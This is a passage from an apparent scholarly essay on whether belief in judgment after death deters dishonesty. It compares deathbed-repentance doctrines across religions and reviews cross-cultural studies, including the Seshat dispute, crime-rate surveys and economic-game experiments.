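Rabbi Eliezer, a Jewish sage of the first and second centuries, advises people in the Mishnah, the early collection of rabbinic teaching, to repent one day before they die. In the Talmud, as translated in Sefaria's *Shabbat 153a*, his students ask whether anyone knows which day that will be. He answers that a person should therefore repent today, in case he dies tomorrow, and so spend his whole life repenting. Another rabbinic work, quoted in Ohr Somayach's *Repent While Alive*, compares the dead to travellers who went to sea without bread or water and can't find any there.

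Uncertainty about when life will end gives a believer a reason to repent every day, just as uncertainty about the last round gives players in a repeated game a reason to keep cooperating. The advice can also console people who have failed to repent, because it can assure even an old man that he has not delayed too long. In a Hasidic reading, published in Sefaria's *One Day Before Your Death*, a rabbi tells a man that returning to God for even one day in his life is worth more than any wealth.

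Theravada Buddhism, the main form of Buddhism in Sri Lanka and much of Southeast Asia, has no judge. Karma, the moral force of intentional acts, shapes later lives. According to an article in the Buddhist magazine Tricycle, karma produced close to death is especially powerful. Anger or attachment in the last moments can lead to a worse rebirth despite a lifetime of good habits, and wholesome thoughts can lead to a better one despite bad habits.

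A wrongdoer's earlier deeds still count even if his last thought is good. The scholar Rupert Gethin discusses a passage from the early scriptures about a man who harms others, steals and is reborn in hell. Some other bad act may have caused that rebirth, or a mistaken view he adopted as he died. He will still experience the results of the harm and the thefts, in this life or a later one. A good last thought could therefore improve a wrongdoer's next life without cancelling what he did in this one.

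Buddhists disagree about how much the last moment matters. The *Visuddhimagga*, a fifth-century manual, gives it more weight than the early scriptures do. Buddhism A to Z's *The Last Thought Moment* objects that stressing the last thought neglects its cause, since each thought depends on the one before it, back through the person's life. On this view, a man who has cheated for decades can't count on having a generous thought as he dies.

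### Whether anyone else can pay

The Holy See recommends that Catholics help the souls in purgatory through prayers, above all the Mass, and through almsgiving, works of penance and indulgences, by which the Church remits punishment still due for forgiven sins. Such help can ease purification but can't rescue anyone from hell. The medieval guilds' threat to stop praying for a cheat therefore worked only on a man who expected to reach purgatory. In Ibn Kathir's commentary, by contrast, someone who dies an unbeliever could not ransom himself even with enough gold to fill the earth.

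Taylor was an Anglican and did not rely on prayers for souls in purgatory, but he thought that a debt could pass to a man's children. If a father seized land and his son keeps it from the same victim, the son can expect to inherit a curse with the land until he gives it back. Taylor also warned parents that God sometimes punishes children for their parents' unfinished repentance, and told them to "leave no arrears" for their descendants. This gives a dying father who cares mostly about his sons a reason to be honest with his creditors. But the punishment falls in this life on people who did not commit the wrong, so it doesn't depend on the father surviving death.

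Some Christians, most famously the followers of the sixteenth-century reformer John Calvin, believe in predestination, the doctrine that God chose before the world began whom to save. A lie can't change that verdict, so the extra punishment for it, *S*, is zero. Many Calvinists have nevertheless treated an upright life as a sign that God has chosen them. A man who wants to believe he is saved may therefore avoid lying because a lie would suggest that he isn't, even though it couldn't change his fate. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is rational, but an anxious believer may follow it anyway.

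| Doctrine | Who observes | What counts | When the account closes | Late pardon | Payment by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian, spells 125 and 30B | Gods, and the person's own heart | The whole life | At the weighing, after death | None, but a spell may silence the heart | A scribe supplies the spell for a fee |
| Catholic | God | State at death decides heaven or hell; earlier faults can require purification | At death | Yes, if sincere | Yes, for souls in purgatory only |
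| Islamic, Qur'an 4:18 | God | Deeds, faith and timely repentance | When the soul reaches the throat | Yes, until then | No ransom for someone who dies an unbeliever |
| Rabbinic, Rabbi Eliezer | God | A life of daily repentance | At death | Yes, but nobody knows the last day | Outside the scope of his advice |
| Theravada | Nobody; karma needs no judge | All intentional acts, with extra weight on those near death | It stays open across later lives | None, though a good last thought can improve the next birth | Relatives commonly dedicate merit to the dead |
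| Predestination | God | God's choice | Before birth | None | None |

### Sin now, repent later

Any doctrine that offers full pardon at the end gives people a reason to wait for it. The apostle Paul warned Christians about this in his letter to the Romans, written in the 50s CE. He writes that God is patient in order to lead people to repentance, and that those who stay stubborn are "storing up wrath" for themselves. Intertextual Bible sets this passage beside Rabbi Eliezer's advice.

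Baptism made the temptation stronger, because Christians believed that it washed away every earlier sin and that nobody could receive it twice. Someone baptised at thirty who died at sixty would have to answer for the thirty years in between, whereas baptism on his deathbed would cover all sixty. The early Church offered penance for grave sins committed after baptism, but only once, and the penalties were public and severe. Taylor notes that some penitents waited seven or thirteen years, or until they were dying, before the Church readmitted them. Many people therefore put off penance as well. From the sixth century, Irish churches developed another form of penance, which became private and repeatable. Sinners no longer had to save their one pardon for the end, though a repeatable pardon may also do less to deter the next sin.

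The best-known late baptism is that of the Roman emperor Constantine in 337. According to Eusebius of Caesarea's *The Life of the blessed Emperor Constantine*, the emperor fell ill, decided that his life was ending and sought baptism, firmly believing that it would purify his soul of whatever wrongs he had committed. An editor's note to the passage quotes the historian Edward Gibbon, who thought that many converts considered it unwise to hurry a rite they could not repeat.

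Constantine gave a different reason for delaying baptism. Eusebius of Caesarea records a speech in which he tells the bishops that he had hoped to be baptised in the river Jordan, as Jesus was, and promises to live by a suitable rule if he recovers. Eusebius admired Constantine and did not want to portray him as a schemer, so the speech doesn't settle his motives. The account shows that Constantine thought a late baptism would work, but not that he sinned more freely because he expected one.

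The theologian Augustine of Hippo gives better evidence that people used the delay of baptism as a licence to sin. In his *Confessions*, translated on the website Bibliothek der Kirchenväter, he asks why his own baptism was postponed when he was a boy, and recalls hearing people say on all sides, "let him act as he likes, for he is not yet baptized". He complains that nobody says a sick man may as well take more wounds because he isn't cured yet. Augustine was arguing against the custom and may have exaggerated how common the remark was, but he expected readers to recognise it.

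By the seventeenth century, preachers had turned from attacking delayed baptism to attacking deathbed confession. Taylor did so in two sermons that first appeared in *XXVIII Sermons Preached at Golden Grove* (1651). He describes a man who gives his youth to lust, his middle age to ambition and his old age to greed. On his deathbed the man plans to think a few godly thoughts, send for a priest, take the sacrament, leave his goods to his friends and give something to the poor. In *Holy Dying*, Taylor compares such repentance to washing a corpse, which cleans only the skin. He adds, in the section *Of the Practice of the Grace of Repentance*, that the hope of late pardon removes "the great curb of religion, of fear and hope".

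### Replies to the plan

Preachers often reply that death may come without warning. In *Oration 40*, a sermon given in Constantinople on 6 January 381, Gregory of Nazianzus urged his listeners not to put off baptism. In an extract published as *Repent and Be Baptized*, he also appealed to ambition. Someone who leaves time between baptism and death can have good deeds recorded in place of the bad ones, and so earn a reward as well as escape the fire.

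The danger of sudden death deters people more if they firmly believe in judgment. Using the earlier figures, suppose a lie is worth 10, the punishment is 1,000, and the liar will be fully pardoned unless he dies before he can ask. If he is certain of judgment, a chance of sudden death above 1% is enough to deter him. If he thinks the chance of judgment is only 5%, the chance of sudden death must be above 20%. The warning therefore works best on devout people. It does not work on someone who already has a priest with him, because he can ask for pardon immediately.

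Pope Leo I defended a lenient rule on deathbed pardon by warning that a sinner who waits for it may die first. In *Letter CVIII*, written in 452 to a bishop in Gaul, he instructs priests not to refuse pardon to the dying. If a man has lost his voice, they must accept a request made by signs, and if he can't make signs, the word of believers who heard him ask earlier. But Leo calls it most perilous to leave repentance to the last few hours. A sinner who dies before absolution can't obtain it afterwards, and God alone will decide his case. Leo thought fear of this would be good for everyone.

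Another reply is that repentance must be sincere, and a plan to repent suggests that it won't be. The Jewish website Hidabroot argues that someone who truly regretted a sin could not go on committing it while he waited. Taylor objects that fear of death can stop a man from acting on a desire without changing it. A drunkard will refuse wine while someone holds a dagger to his throat, but drink again when the dagger is gone. Taylor also doubts that a dying man can meaningfully resolve to be chaste, since illness has already removed the temptation. In *Holy Dying* he says the same of generosity, which is no virtue if "we part with our money when we cannot keep it".

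Taylor also claims that the plan defeats itself. To repent is to wish that one had never sinned, so anyone who sins in the hope of repenting is hoping for misery. He compares this to recruiting a man for treason by promising that he will be hanged for it. Taylor admits that the comparison works only if late repentance is painful and pardon leaves something to fear. If God forgave everything on easy terms, he says, the sinner would have had his pleasure and would have nothing to regret. More persuasively, he argues that every repetition makes a sin harder to give up, so the planner is leaving repentance to the time when he will love the sin most. Milchtaich and Weiss modelled the reverse process, in which people who practise cooperation come to prefer it.

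None of this shows that late repentance is always insincere. In *Death-bed repentance* (1833), Gorham Abbott argues that it is never too late to repent sincerely, though repentance near death is seldom sincere. His example is the thief crucified beside Jesus, who repented and was pardoned in his last hour. Abbott thinks the Bible includes this case to keep people from despairing, and includes no others so that they won't count on a late pardon.

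Restitution is a more practical requirement, because other people can check whether it has been made. Taylor quotes the prophet Ezekiel, who promises life to a wicked man if he gives up his sins, returns what he took as a pledge and gives back what he stole. Taylor extends this to damage done to a neighbour's reputation. A debtor who has to pay before God will pardon him can't keep both the money and the pardon, so the value of the lie, *g*, falls to nothing if he repents. A long wait for pardon then gains him only the use of the money in the meantime. But a man may have spent what he stole, and he can't give back a life. Taylor requires the sinner to restore only what he can, which could reward someone who spends the money before repenting.

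The last reply is a defense of late pardon itself. Cyprian, a third-century bishop of Carthage, had to decide how to treat Christians who had sacrificed to pagan gods. In *The Epistles of Cyprian*, he argues that the Church should help them when they are dying, because nobody can confess after death and nobody will repent if repentance brings no benefit. If a man who had expected damnation can hope for pardon, he has something to lose by committing another crime, and so a reason to stop.

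This conflicts with Taylor's aim of keeping people honest when they are young. A sermon once attributed to Caesarius, a sixth-century bishop in Gaul, tells sinners not to wait until the last moment to seek penance, when they may be unable to perform it (quoted by Triablogue, 2026, a Protestant blog). The sermon is stricter than Leo, who would have absolved the dying sinner.

### What each rule does to the last act

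Suppose a woman denies a debt in the morning so that her children can keep the money, and she dies that night. If she has lived badly and believes Taylor, she may think it is already too late to repent and that one more lie will make little difference. Taylor's rule protects the people who dealt with her at forty better than it protects her last creditor. Leo's rule protects the last creditor better, because she can still hope for pardon on her last afternoon, but it gives her more reason to put off reform at forty. If pardon also requires restitution, she has to tell the truth about the debt to get it, and the creditor is paid.

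Under the Catholic rule and the broader reading of Qur'an 4:18, she still has the afternoon to repent, but she would have had no time if she had lied with her last breath. Both rules therefore work well against a lie at the final moment but not against one told hours earlier, unless she has to undo the wrong. Rabbi Eliezer's advice narrows that gap for someone who doesn't know which day is her last, but not for someone who does.

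An Egyptian who trusts spell 30B of the Book of the Dead has no more reason to be honest on his last day than on any other, since the spell would also stop his heart from testifying against him about that day. Belief in predestination doesn't deter cheating at the end of life either, unless the believer reads her own conduct as a sign of her fate.

Theravada teaching gives the end of life extra weight, because a malicious act or thought near death may decide the next birth. Earlier deeds still have their own results, so karma avoids the weakness of a judge who considers only the end of life. But the extra weight falls on the dying person's state of mind, and a woman who calmly tells a lie out of love for her children may not think her last thoughts are bad.

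## Comparisons between societies

People who are taught that cheats will be judged after death may behave no differently, since they may doubt the doctrine, misunderstand it or expect to be pardoned. If the doctrine does change behavior, societies that believe in it should differ from societies that don't. Researchers have looked for such differences among Pacific islanders before their conversion to Christianity or Islam, in societies of the past ten thousand years, from villages to empires, and in surveys from dozens of modern countries. Much of this work tests one of two hypotheses that are easy to confuse.

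### Two hypotheses about what the belief does

The supernatural punishment hypothesis starts from the risks of punishing people. A villager who confronts a thief risks a fight, while neighbours who stay at home gain just as much if the thefts stop. Each villager therefore has a reason to leave the punishing to someone else. *Supernatural Punishment and the Evolution of Cooperation* calls people who do this "second-order" non-cooperators, because they cooperate in everything except punishing cheats. If would-be thieves already fear a god or a ghost, nobody has to take the risk. The fear may also benefit the person who feels it, by keeping him out of trouble with his neighbours. Dominic Johnson developed the hypothesis with Oliver Krueger and later with Jesse Bering. It could apply even to a village of fifty people who fear an ancestor's ghost, because it requires neither a large society nor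 an important god.

The psychologist Ara Norenzayan and his colleagues proposed the big gods hypothesis to explain how large societies became possible. As McKay and Whitehouse explain in *Religion and Morality* (2014), people in small communities know one another and easily detect cheats, but in larger societies cheats can hide among strangers. Norenzayan and his colleagues argue that gods who watched everyone made hiding harder, so groups that believed in such gods prospered and spread their religion.

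The big gods hypothesis is partly about last encounters, since strangers who trade once may never meet again, but it isn't about the end of life. In its early form, the hypothesis was that belief in moralizing gods drove the first rise of large societies, so the belief should have appeared before them. In a later form, the belief was one of several things that helped societies hold together and grow once they were already large. The later form is harder to refute because it allows for the belief appearing after the growth had begun.

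### Gods and chiefs in Austronesia

Older comparisons found moralizing gods more often in larger societies. In *Pulotu*, which describes their database of Pacific and Southeast Asian religions, Watts, Sheehan and colleagues (2015) give three reasons to distrust this pattern. First, two neighbouring peoples may share a god and a system of chiefs because both inherited them from the same ancestors, in which case they count as one piece of evidence, not two. Second, most of the moralizing high gods in the older databases belonged to Christian or Muslim peoples. Third, a correlation can't show whether the gods or the chiefs came first.

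Austronesian peoples spread from Taiwan as far as Madagascar and Easter Island, and many had little contact with world religions until recent centuries. *Broad supernatural punishment but not moralizing high gods* (Watts, Greenhill and colleagues, 2015) covers 96 of their cultures. According to Scientific American's *Complex Societies Evolved without Belief in All-Powerful Deity*, 37 of these believed in some form of supernatural punishment for wrongs against other people, for example by ancestral spirits. Only six believed in a moralizing high god, a supreme god who punishes such wrongs. The researchers classed 22 of the cultures as politically complex, which means they had several levels of chiefs, according to Nautilus' *Which comes first big cities or big gods*.

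Watts and his colleagues used the family tree of Austronesian languages as a stand-in for the family tree of the cultures, and estimated how often cultures had gained or lost each trait along its branches. If high gods help to build chiefdoms, simple cultures with a high god should have become complex at a higher rate than simple cultures without one. They found no support for this. Complex cultures acquired high gods at a higher rate than simple cultures did. The broader kind of supernatural punishment came before political complexity, and Watts and his colleagues concluded that it had helped to drive that complexity.

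This result favours the supernatural punishment hypothesis over the early form of the big gods hypothesis, but six cultures are very few for estimating how high gods arise and what follows them. Norenzayan told Scientific American that he wasn't surprised, because no Austronesian society had ever become a state and he had never expected the hypothesis to hold everywhere. Watts and colleagues, however, describe Hawaii and the Southern Toraja of Sulawesi as large, complex states, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as a state. The sample also leaves out Java and Bali, where Islam and Hinduism had changed religious life before anyone described the traditional beliefs in detail. Java had some of the region's most powerful kingdoms, so Norenzayan is right that the study provides little evidence about very large societies.

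### The Seshat dispute

Whitehouse, François and colleagues (2019) ran the largest test in *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history*, which they later retracted. They drew on 414 societies in 30 regions from Seshat, a databank in which researchers record features of past societies century by century. They combined 51 measures, including population, territory and levels of government, into one score for social complexity. They counted a society as having moralizing gods if its people believed in a high god who enforced morality, or in any supernatural punishment for unfairness, failure to reciprocate or disloyalty to the group.

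Twelve regions had data from both before and after the first recorded appearance of moralizing gods. On average, complexity grew more than five times as fast before the gods appeared as it did afterwards. In ten of the twelve regions, the gods appeared within a century of a society passing a complexity score typical of societies of about a million people. Whitehouse and colleagues concluded that belief in moralizing gods did not create large societies, though it might have helped hold together empires of many peoples. Standardized religious rituals appeared about 1,100 years before the gods on average, and the researchers thought these rituals mattered more in the early stages of a society's growth.

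#### Missing records

Edward Slingerland, a historian of religion and a colleague of Norenzayan, complained in Scientific American's *Big Religion May Have Gotten Too Much Credit* that many Seshat entries listed no expert who had checked them. Patrick Savage, one of the paper's lead authors, replied that nobody could have recruited experts to check all 47,613 records. Russell Gray, who had worked on the Austronesian study, praised the paper in the same article and said it had substantially damaged the big gods hypothesis.

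Two years later, Slingerland, Norenzayan and Gray were among the critics who showed that the result depended on how the Seshat team had treated gaps in the record. In *Treatment of missing data determines conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021) found that 490 of the 801 observations of moralizing gods, or 61%, were labelled "unknown" in the databank. The Seshat team's code had changed all of these to absences, and the team's paper did not mention it. In the twelve regions, only one observation before the gods' first appearance recorded a known absence, and other historians disputed it.

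Researchers who treat missing records as a sign that a belief was absent can date the belief too late. Suppose people in some region came to believe in a punishing god in 500 BCE, but nobody wrote about it until 300 CE. These researchers would date the belief to 300 CE, by which time the region has scribes and probably a large government. Beheim and colleagues give the real example of Hawaii, where Seshat dated moralizing gods to the arrival of Europeans who could write about them, though Hawaiians had probably believed in supernatural punishment long before.

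The critics moved the first appearance of moralizing gods back by one century in each of the twelve regions and reran the original analysis. The result reversed, with complexity growing almost twice as fast after the gods appeared as before. When the critics left out the unknown observations, their model put the probable emergence of the gods about 960 years before the first record. That estimate is also shaky, because it uses societies with records to guess what people believed in societies without them. The reanalysis shows that the 2019 data could not settle the order of events, but it doesn't establish that the gods came first.

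Beheim and colleagues also point out that Seshat had separate entries for gods who punished murder and violations of property rights, which the 2019 analysis ignored. The omission is serious in a study of how religion makes strangers trustworthy, since a merchant who deals with strangers benefits if they believe a god punishes theft.

Six of the critics disclosed that they worked on a competing database, the Database of Religious History. Contributors to that project also published *Historians respond to Whitehouse et al. (2019)* (2020), which objects to how the Seshat team turned historical evidence into codes. For twelve societies in China's Middle Yellow River Valley, Seshat's codes for religion and ritual matched specialists' codes in fewer than a third of cases.

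#### The retraction and the second attempt

The Seshat team retracted the paper in 2021. *Big Gods and big science* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) quotes the retraction note, in which the team accepts that it should have entered absences and inferred absences in the databank instead of converting unknowns during the analysis. The team kept its conclusion despite this procedural error.

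Its two new analyses appeared with replies from other scholars in a 2023 issue of the journal *Religion, Brain & Behavior*. In *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, Whitehouse, François and colleagues (2021) corrected and extended the original study and again found that the largest increases in complexity came before big gods. In *Explaining the Rise of Moralizing Religions*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2021) also looked for the causes of both complexity and big gods.

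A score based on seven features replaced the yes-or-no question about moralizing gods. The features include whether supernatural powers care mainly about how people treat one another, whether punishment is certain, and whether ordinary people believe in it. A society with all seven features scores 1, and each missing feature halves the score, so a society with five of them scores 0.25. In the 19 regions where societies passed a complexity level typical of about 200,000 people, the main rise in this score came about 300 years later on average.

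Turchin and colleagues then tried to predict how complex a society would be from conditions a century earlier. More advanced weapons, the use of cavalry and higher crop yields all predicted greater complexity. A higher score for moralizing religion did not, as its estimated effect (−0.038 on a standardized scale) was statistically indistinguishable from zero. When they tried to predict moralizing religion instead, much the same military and agricultural conditions predicted it, but complexity did not. They concluded that war and farming had produced both large states and moralizing religions, which would explain why the two so often occur together.

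They also tried to deal with the problem of dates. In one version of the analysis, they counted a society as soon as it showed any of the seven features, which moved the first appearance of supernatural punishment back by a mean of about 1,000 years and a median of 450. They still found no effect on complexity. In another version, they dropped the uncertain cases, and the main results held.

According to Turchin and colleagues, Benjamin Purzycki and his co-authors still objected that the team had simply relabelled its missing values as inferred absences. The team answered that it had published 210 pages of historical narrative and 219 pages of tables to justify its codes. For the Paris Basin before the Roman period, for example, it inferred that religion was not mainly concerned with morality, because no known pre-Christian polytheism in Europe was. It also inferred that people there believed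 in supernatural punishment for breaking oaths, because related languages across Europe and Asia preserve similar oath formulas.

These inferences are much better than converting blanks into zeros without explanation, because other historians can inspect them and disagree. But they still project beliefs back over many centuries that left no texts. Purzycki and his co-authors also objected that the data alone can't show the direction of causation. The team replied that a later development can't have caused an earlier one. That is true, but it helps only if the dates are right, and the two sides dispute the dates for societies without writing.

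The new studies count against the claim that moralizing religion drove the growth of states, but they are much less informative about whether it made anyone more honest. Their measures of complexity don't cover whether people kept promises or paid their debts. Growth is also a poor guide to honesty, because a state can grow by conquest while its subjects cheat as much as before, and people in a village can become more honest without the village growing.

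The problem of the last chance to cheat may also help explain the link with war. A soldier who holds his position when he expects to be killed can't be rewarded later in this life, so a state that fights often could benefit from belief in rewards and punishments after death. Turchin and colleagues propose a more general explanation, that states whose people cooperated well were more likely to survive. They concede that there is little direct evidence linking war to these beliefs, and their data don't cover how individual soldiers behaved.

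### Belief as a way to police other people

If moralizing religion did little to help societies grow, something else must explain its popularity. Fitouchi, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Prosocial religions as folk-technologies of mutual policing* that people promote belief in supernatural punishment because they want to control one another.

In a hypothetical valley, herders share a pasture. Each wants the others to graze fewer animals, but none can watch the pasture all day. One herder thinks his neighbours would take less if they feared the spirits, so he tells them that the spirits punish greed. His neighbours don't trust him either, so they tell him the same thing. Soon everyone in the valley professes the belief, and anyone who questions it seems to be planning to cheat. This can happen even if fear doesn't make people honest, as long as the herders think it works on others.

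People who hear the threat may accept it because it seems to explain why misfortunes happen and because professing it makes them look trustworthy. Fitouchi and colleagues say that the same motives can produce exploitative religions, in which powerful people use the threat to extract benefits from weaker ones. They also use the account to explain why moralizing religions have declined in modern societies. People seem to support these beliefs as long as they think others need them to behave well, so support should fall once they trust other safeguards.

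This account removes one common argument for the deterrent effect, that a belief so widespread must have been useful to the groups that held it. In the herders' valley, the belief could spread even if it did not save any grass. But the effect could still be real, because the herders' theory of human nature might be correct. Only evidence about how people behave can settle whether it is. The account also fits some religious writing on late repentance. Jeremy Taylor, for example, was worried about other people's sins when he complained that the hope of a late pardon removed the restraint of fear.

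A dying man has little to gain by frightening his neighbours into honesty, unless he is worried about how they will treat his children. If he still fears judgment when he is alone, he probably believes the threat himself. Private fear near death would therefore be better evidence of sincere belief than a lifetime of public statements, though it would not show that the fear had made him honest.

### Heaven, hell and modern surveys

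In *Beliefs about God, the afterlife and morality*, Atkinson and Bourrat used survey data to compare people's religious beliefs with how far they thought various wrongs could be justified. Belief in God and belief in an afterlife each predicted people's answers separately. The relationship remained after the researchers controlled for education, denomination, attendance at services and country. Controlling for country means the result doesn't simply reflect differences between religious and secular nations.

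The survey measured opinions, but people often do things they consider wrong. Religious people may also feel obliged to give strict answers to an interviewer. Some people who believe in an afterlife expect a pleasant one for everybody, so the belief does not always involve a threat.

Shariff and Rhemtulla (2012), in *Divergent Effects of Beliefs in Heaven and Hell on National Crime Rates*, come closer to measuring conduct. They compared the shares of each country's population that believed in heaven and in hell with official rates for ten crimes, mostly from 2003 to 2008. The belief figures came from surveys of 143,197 people in 67 countries, conducted between 1981 and 2007. When the other belief was held constant, countries with more belief in hell had less crime, and countries with more belief in heaven had more.

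This is roughly what the deterrence inequality predicts. A person who believes in heaven but not hell may be sure that God exists and just as sure that they will escape punishment. They have a high *c* (confidence in judgment) but expect to lose nothing by cheating.

The reported effects are very large. Belief in hell has a standardized coefficient of −1.94 for average crime, and belief in heaven has one of 1.96. A rise of one standard deviation in belief in hell, with belief in heaven held constant, would go with a fall of nearly two standard deviations in crime. After Shariff and Rhemtulla controlled for 13 other factors, including national income, inequality and the imprisonment rate, the coefficients were still −1.70 and 1.82.

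Coefficients this large are possible only because countries where many people believe in heaven tend to have many who believe in hell. The original pair of coefficients implies a correlation of at least 0.87 between the two beliefs, so few countries, if any, can differ by a full standard deviation in one belief while matching in the other. The coefficients also imply that belief in hell alone is at most weakly correlated with crime, no more strongly than about −0.24. The gap between the two beliefs predicts crime much better, accounting for about 54% of the variation between countries.

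The results for individual crimes are less consistent. Shariff and Rhemtulla warn that, because they ran so many tests, readers should trust only results that meet a strict standard of significance. With the other factors included, the results for both beliefs meet that standard for assault, rape, theft and drug crime, but not for homicide, robbery, burglary, car theft, kidnapping or human trafficking. Official statistics also depend on whether victims report crimes and whether the police record them. This problem affects homicide figures less than most, and the link between homicide and either belief is fairly weak.

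#### From countries to people

Even a reliable difference between countries would not show that believers in hell commit fewer crimes. Take two invented countries.

| | Share who believe in hell | Crimes per 1,000 believers | Crimes per 1,000 unbelievers | Crimes per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 80% | 11 | 6 | 10 |
| Country B | 40% | 26 | 16 | 20 |

Country A has twice as much belief in hell and half as much crime, yet in both countries believers commit more crimes than unbelievers. Country A might have less crime because it has better courts or less poverty. A researcher who saw only the first and last columns would wrongly conclude that believers commit fewer crimes than unbelievers.

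Shariff and Rhemtulla recognise this problem. They think the simplest explanation is that people who believe in heaven but not hell take punishment less seriously. But they suggest that widespread belief in a forgiving God might lead a society to value forgiveness over punishment, which could affect crime among believers and unbelievers alike. They prefer the first explanation because it fits laboratory experiments, so the national figures add little independent support for it. They say researchers would need to measure national crime and individual conduct together to distinguish the two explanations.

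The economists Robert Barro and Rachel McCleary extended this kind of comparison to economic growth in a 2003 study. *The Emotional Toll of Hell* describes the main pattern as faster growth in developing countries with more belief in hell, and notes that such countries tend to have weaker secular institutions. If fear of hell can partly substitute for courts, its effect should be largest where courts are weak, so the pattern fits the hypothesis. But growth also depends on trade, education, war and export prices, and a country's growth rate is only indirect evidence of whether its shopkeepers give honest change.

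### Which punishment, and whose last act

These studies differ in how well they separate punishment after death from punishment in this life.

| Study | What it compares | Does it separate the two? | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watts and colleagues | 96 Austronesian cultures | No, it groups beliefs by who punishes | Political complexity |
| Whitehouse and colleagues | 414 past societies | No | Social complexity |
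| Turchin and colleagues | Past societies, by century | Partly | Social complexity and moralizing religion |
| *Beliefs about God, the afterlife and morality* | People in 87 countries | Partly, with separate results for God and the afterlife | Opinions about wrongdoing |
| Shariff and Rhemtulla | 67 countries | Yes, for heaven and hell | Recorded crime |

Turchin and colleagues recorded whether each society expected punishment in this life, after death or both, and calculated a separate score for each kind. A society keeps its full score on a measure if it expects that kind of punishment and gets zero if it doesn't. Societies that expect both kinds therefore get the same score on both measures, so only those that expect one without the other can reveal a difference. The researchers used the scores mainly to study what produces each belief. Their main findings held for both measures, so war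 and farming seem to have encouraged both beliefs in much the same way.

The crime study concerns belief in hell, but mostly among people who are not close to death. Young people commit a large share of crime, and most of them expect to live for decades. If belief in hell reduces crime among the young, it does so at an age when, under the deterrence model, the threat should be weakest, because the punishment is distant and they have plenty of time to repent. If it doesn't, it might still restrain the same people when they are old.

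None of these datasets can show whether belief in judgment after death restrains people who are about to die, because none records how close a person was to death when he acted. Seshat's shortest interval is a century, which is longer than almost any human life. National crime figures combine the acts of healthy and dying people, and they omit most of the wrongs a dying person can still commit. A denied debt, for example, will probably never appear in police statistics, even if the creditor finds out.

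## Experiments on belief, honesty and generosity

In an experiment, researchers can ask someone what they believe about a god and record what that same person does with money. This lets them check whether the people who expect judgment are the ones who behave well, which crime figures for whole countries can't show.

Most of these experiments include a final period, but only within the game. A player alone in a room divides some coins with a stranger who can't respond and will never learn the player's name. The player still expects to go home afterwards and live for years, with plenty of time to repent. The experiments therefore test whether belief restrains people when nobody else can, but not whether it restrains people who are about to die.

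### Coins for distant strangers

Purzycki, Apicella and colleagues (2016), in *Cross-cultural dataset for the evolution of religion and morality project*, describe a game played by 591 people in eight communities, including Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, villagers on a Brazilian island and Buddhists in a Siberian city. The player sits alone with 30 coins, two cups and a die that shows one of two colours. One cup is for the player and the other is for a stranger of the same religion who lives far away. Before each roll, the player mentally picks a cup. If the die shows one colour, the coin should go into that cup, and if it shows the other, into the opposite cup. The stakes totalled about a day's wage, except among the Hadza, who played for maize.

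A player can cheat by pretending to have picked the other cup, and nobody can prove it. An honest player puts 15 coins in the stranger's cup on average, but about one honest player in twenty will put in ten or fewer by chance, so researchers can detect cheating only by averaging the results of many players. In another version, one cup is for the distant stranger and the other is for a believer from the player's own community, so the player can cheat for a neighbour but not for personal gain.

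After the games, the researchers asked four yes-or-no questions about a god whom local people saw as concerned with how they treat one another. They asked whether the god can see into people's hearts, can see what people are doing in a distant town, ever punishes people for their behaviour, and can influence what happens to people after they die.

The team reported in *Nature* that people who rated their god as more knowing and punishing gave more to distant strangers. Dominic Johnson, whose supernatural punishment hypothesis the result supports, called it "the most explicit evidence yet" that such belief had boosted cooperation in human societies, according to *Benjamin Grant Purzycki & CERC in Nature*, a UBC news item. His claim goes further than the data allow, because the study found a correlation between belief and how living people divided coins, and did not measure how societies developed.

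Lang, Purzycki and colleagues extended the work to 2,228 people in *Moralizing gods, impartiality, and religious parochialism across 15 societies* (2019). They preregistered the study, meaning they published their predictions before analysing the data. They also added the dictator game, in which a player divides ten coins between two people as he likes. The table compares people who answered yes to all four questions about their god with people who answered no to all four.

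| Game | The distant believer competes with | Estimated difference for the distant believer | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die and cups, 30 coins | The player | Odds of getting each coin 26% higher | 6% to 49% |
| Die and cups, 30 coins | A local believer | Odds of getting each coin 22% higher | 3% to 45% |
| Dictator game, 10 coins | The player | Up to 1.25 more coins | 0.25 to 2.24 |
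| Dictator game, 10 coins | A local believer | Up to 0.89 more coins | 0.07 to 1.70 |

A 26% rise in the odds is smaller than it sounds. A player who would otherwise put an average of 13.5 of the 30 coins in the stranger's cup would put in about 15.2, which is still enough to move the average from slightly dishonest to honest.

The pattern held after Lang and colleagues controlled for people's opinion of the police and for how far they thought the god rewarded good behaviour. Neither of these, nor belief in less moralizing local gods, reliably predicted how much distant believers received. But players answered the questions about gods after the games, so a player who had just cheated might have preferred to describe a lenient god. At some sites the most common score on these questions was the highest possible, which left few doubters for comparison. At one site the researchers had to discard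 data from 72 people because two assistants had made up results.

The benefit did not clearly extend to people of other religions. When players chose between themselves and a stranger of another religion, belief in a punishing god made no reliable difference in the die game. In the dictator game, it was associated with larger gifts only after the researchers controlled for how close players felt to the other group. A dying man's belief may therefore give a creditor less protection if the creditor doesn't share his religion.

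#### What the four questions leave out

Only one of the four questions is about life after death. A player who thinks the god sees everything and punishes people with illness, but has no power over the dead, scores 0.75 out of 1. So does a player who thinks the god sees everything and never punishes people for their behaviour, but decides what happens to them after death. The question about life after death uses the word "influence", so a player could answer yes whether they believe the god rewards everyone or punishes cheats.

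Purzycki and colleagues published the answers to each question separately for the first eight communities, so other researchers can compare the afterlife question with the rest. The comparison would be rough, because many Hadza and many villagers in inland Tanna, Vanuatu, said they did not know the answers.

The questions are poorly suited to belief in karma. The researchers asked Hindus in Mauritius about Shiva and Buddhists in Siberia about Buddha-Burgan, or "Buddha God". A Buddhist who thinks that karma alone determines rebirth could truthfully say that no god influences what happens after death. This person would then score as less concerned about the afterlife than a Christian who expects God to forgive everyone. Researchers studying karma need to ask whether participants think their present acts affect a later life, and whether they identify with the person who will live it.

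#### Does the god have to care about fairness?

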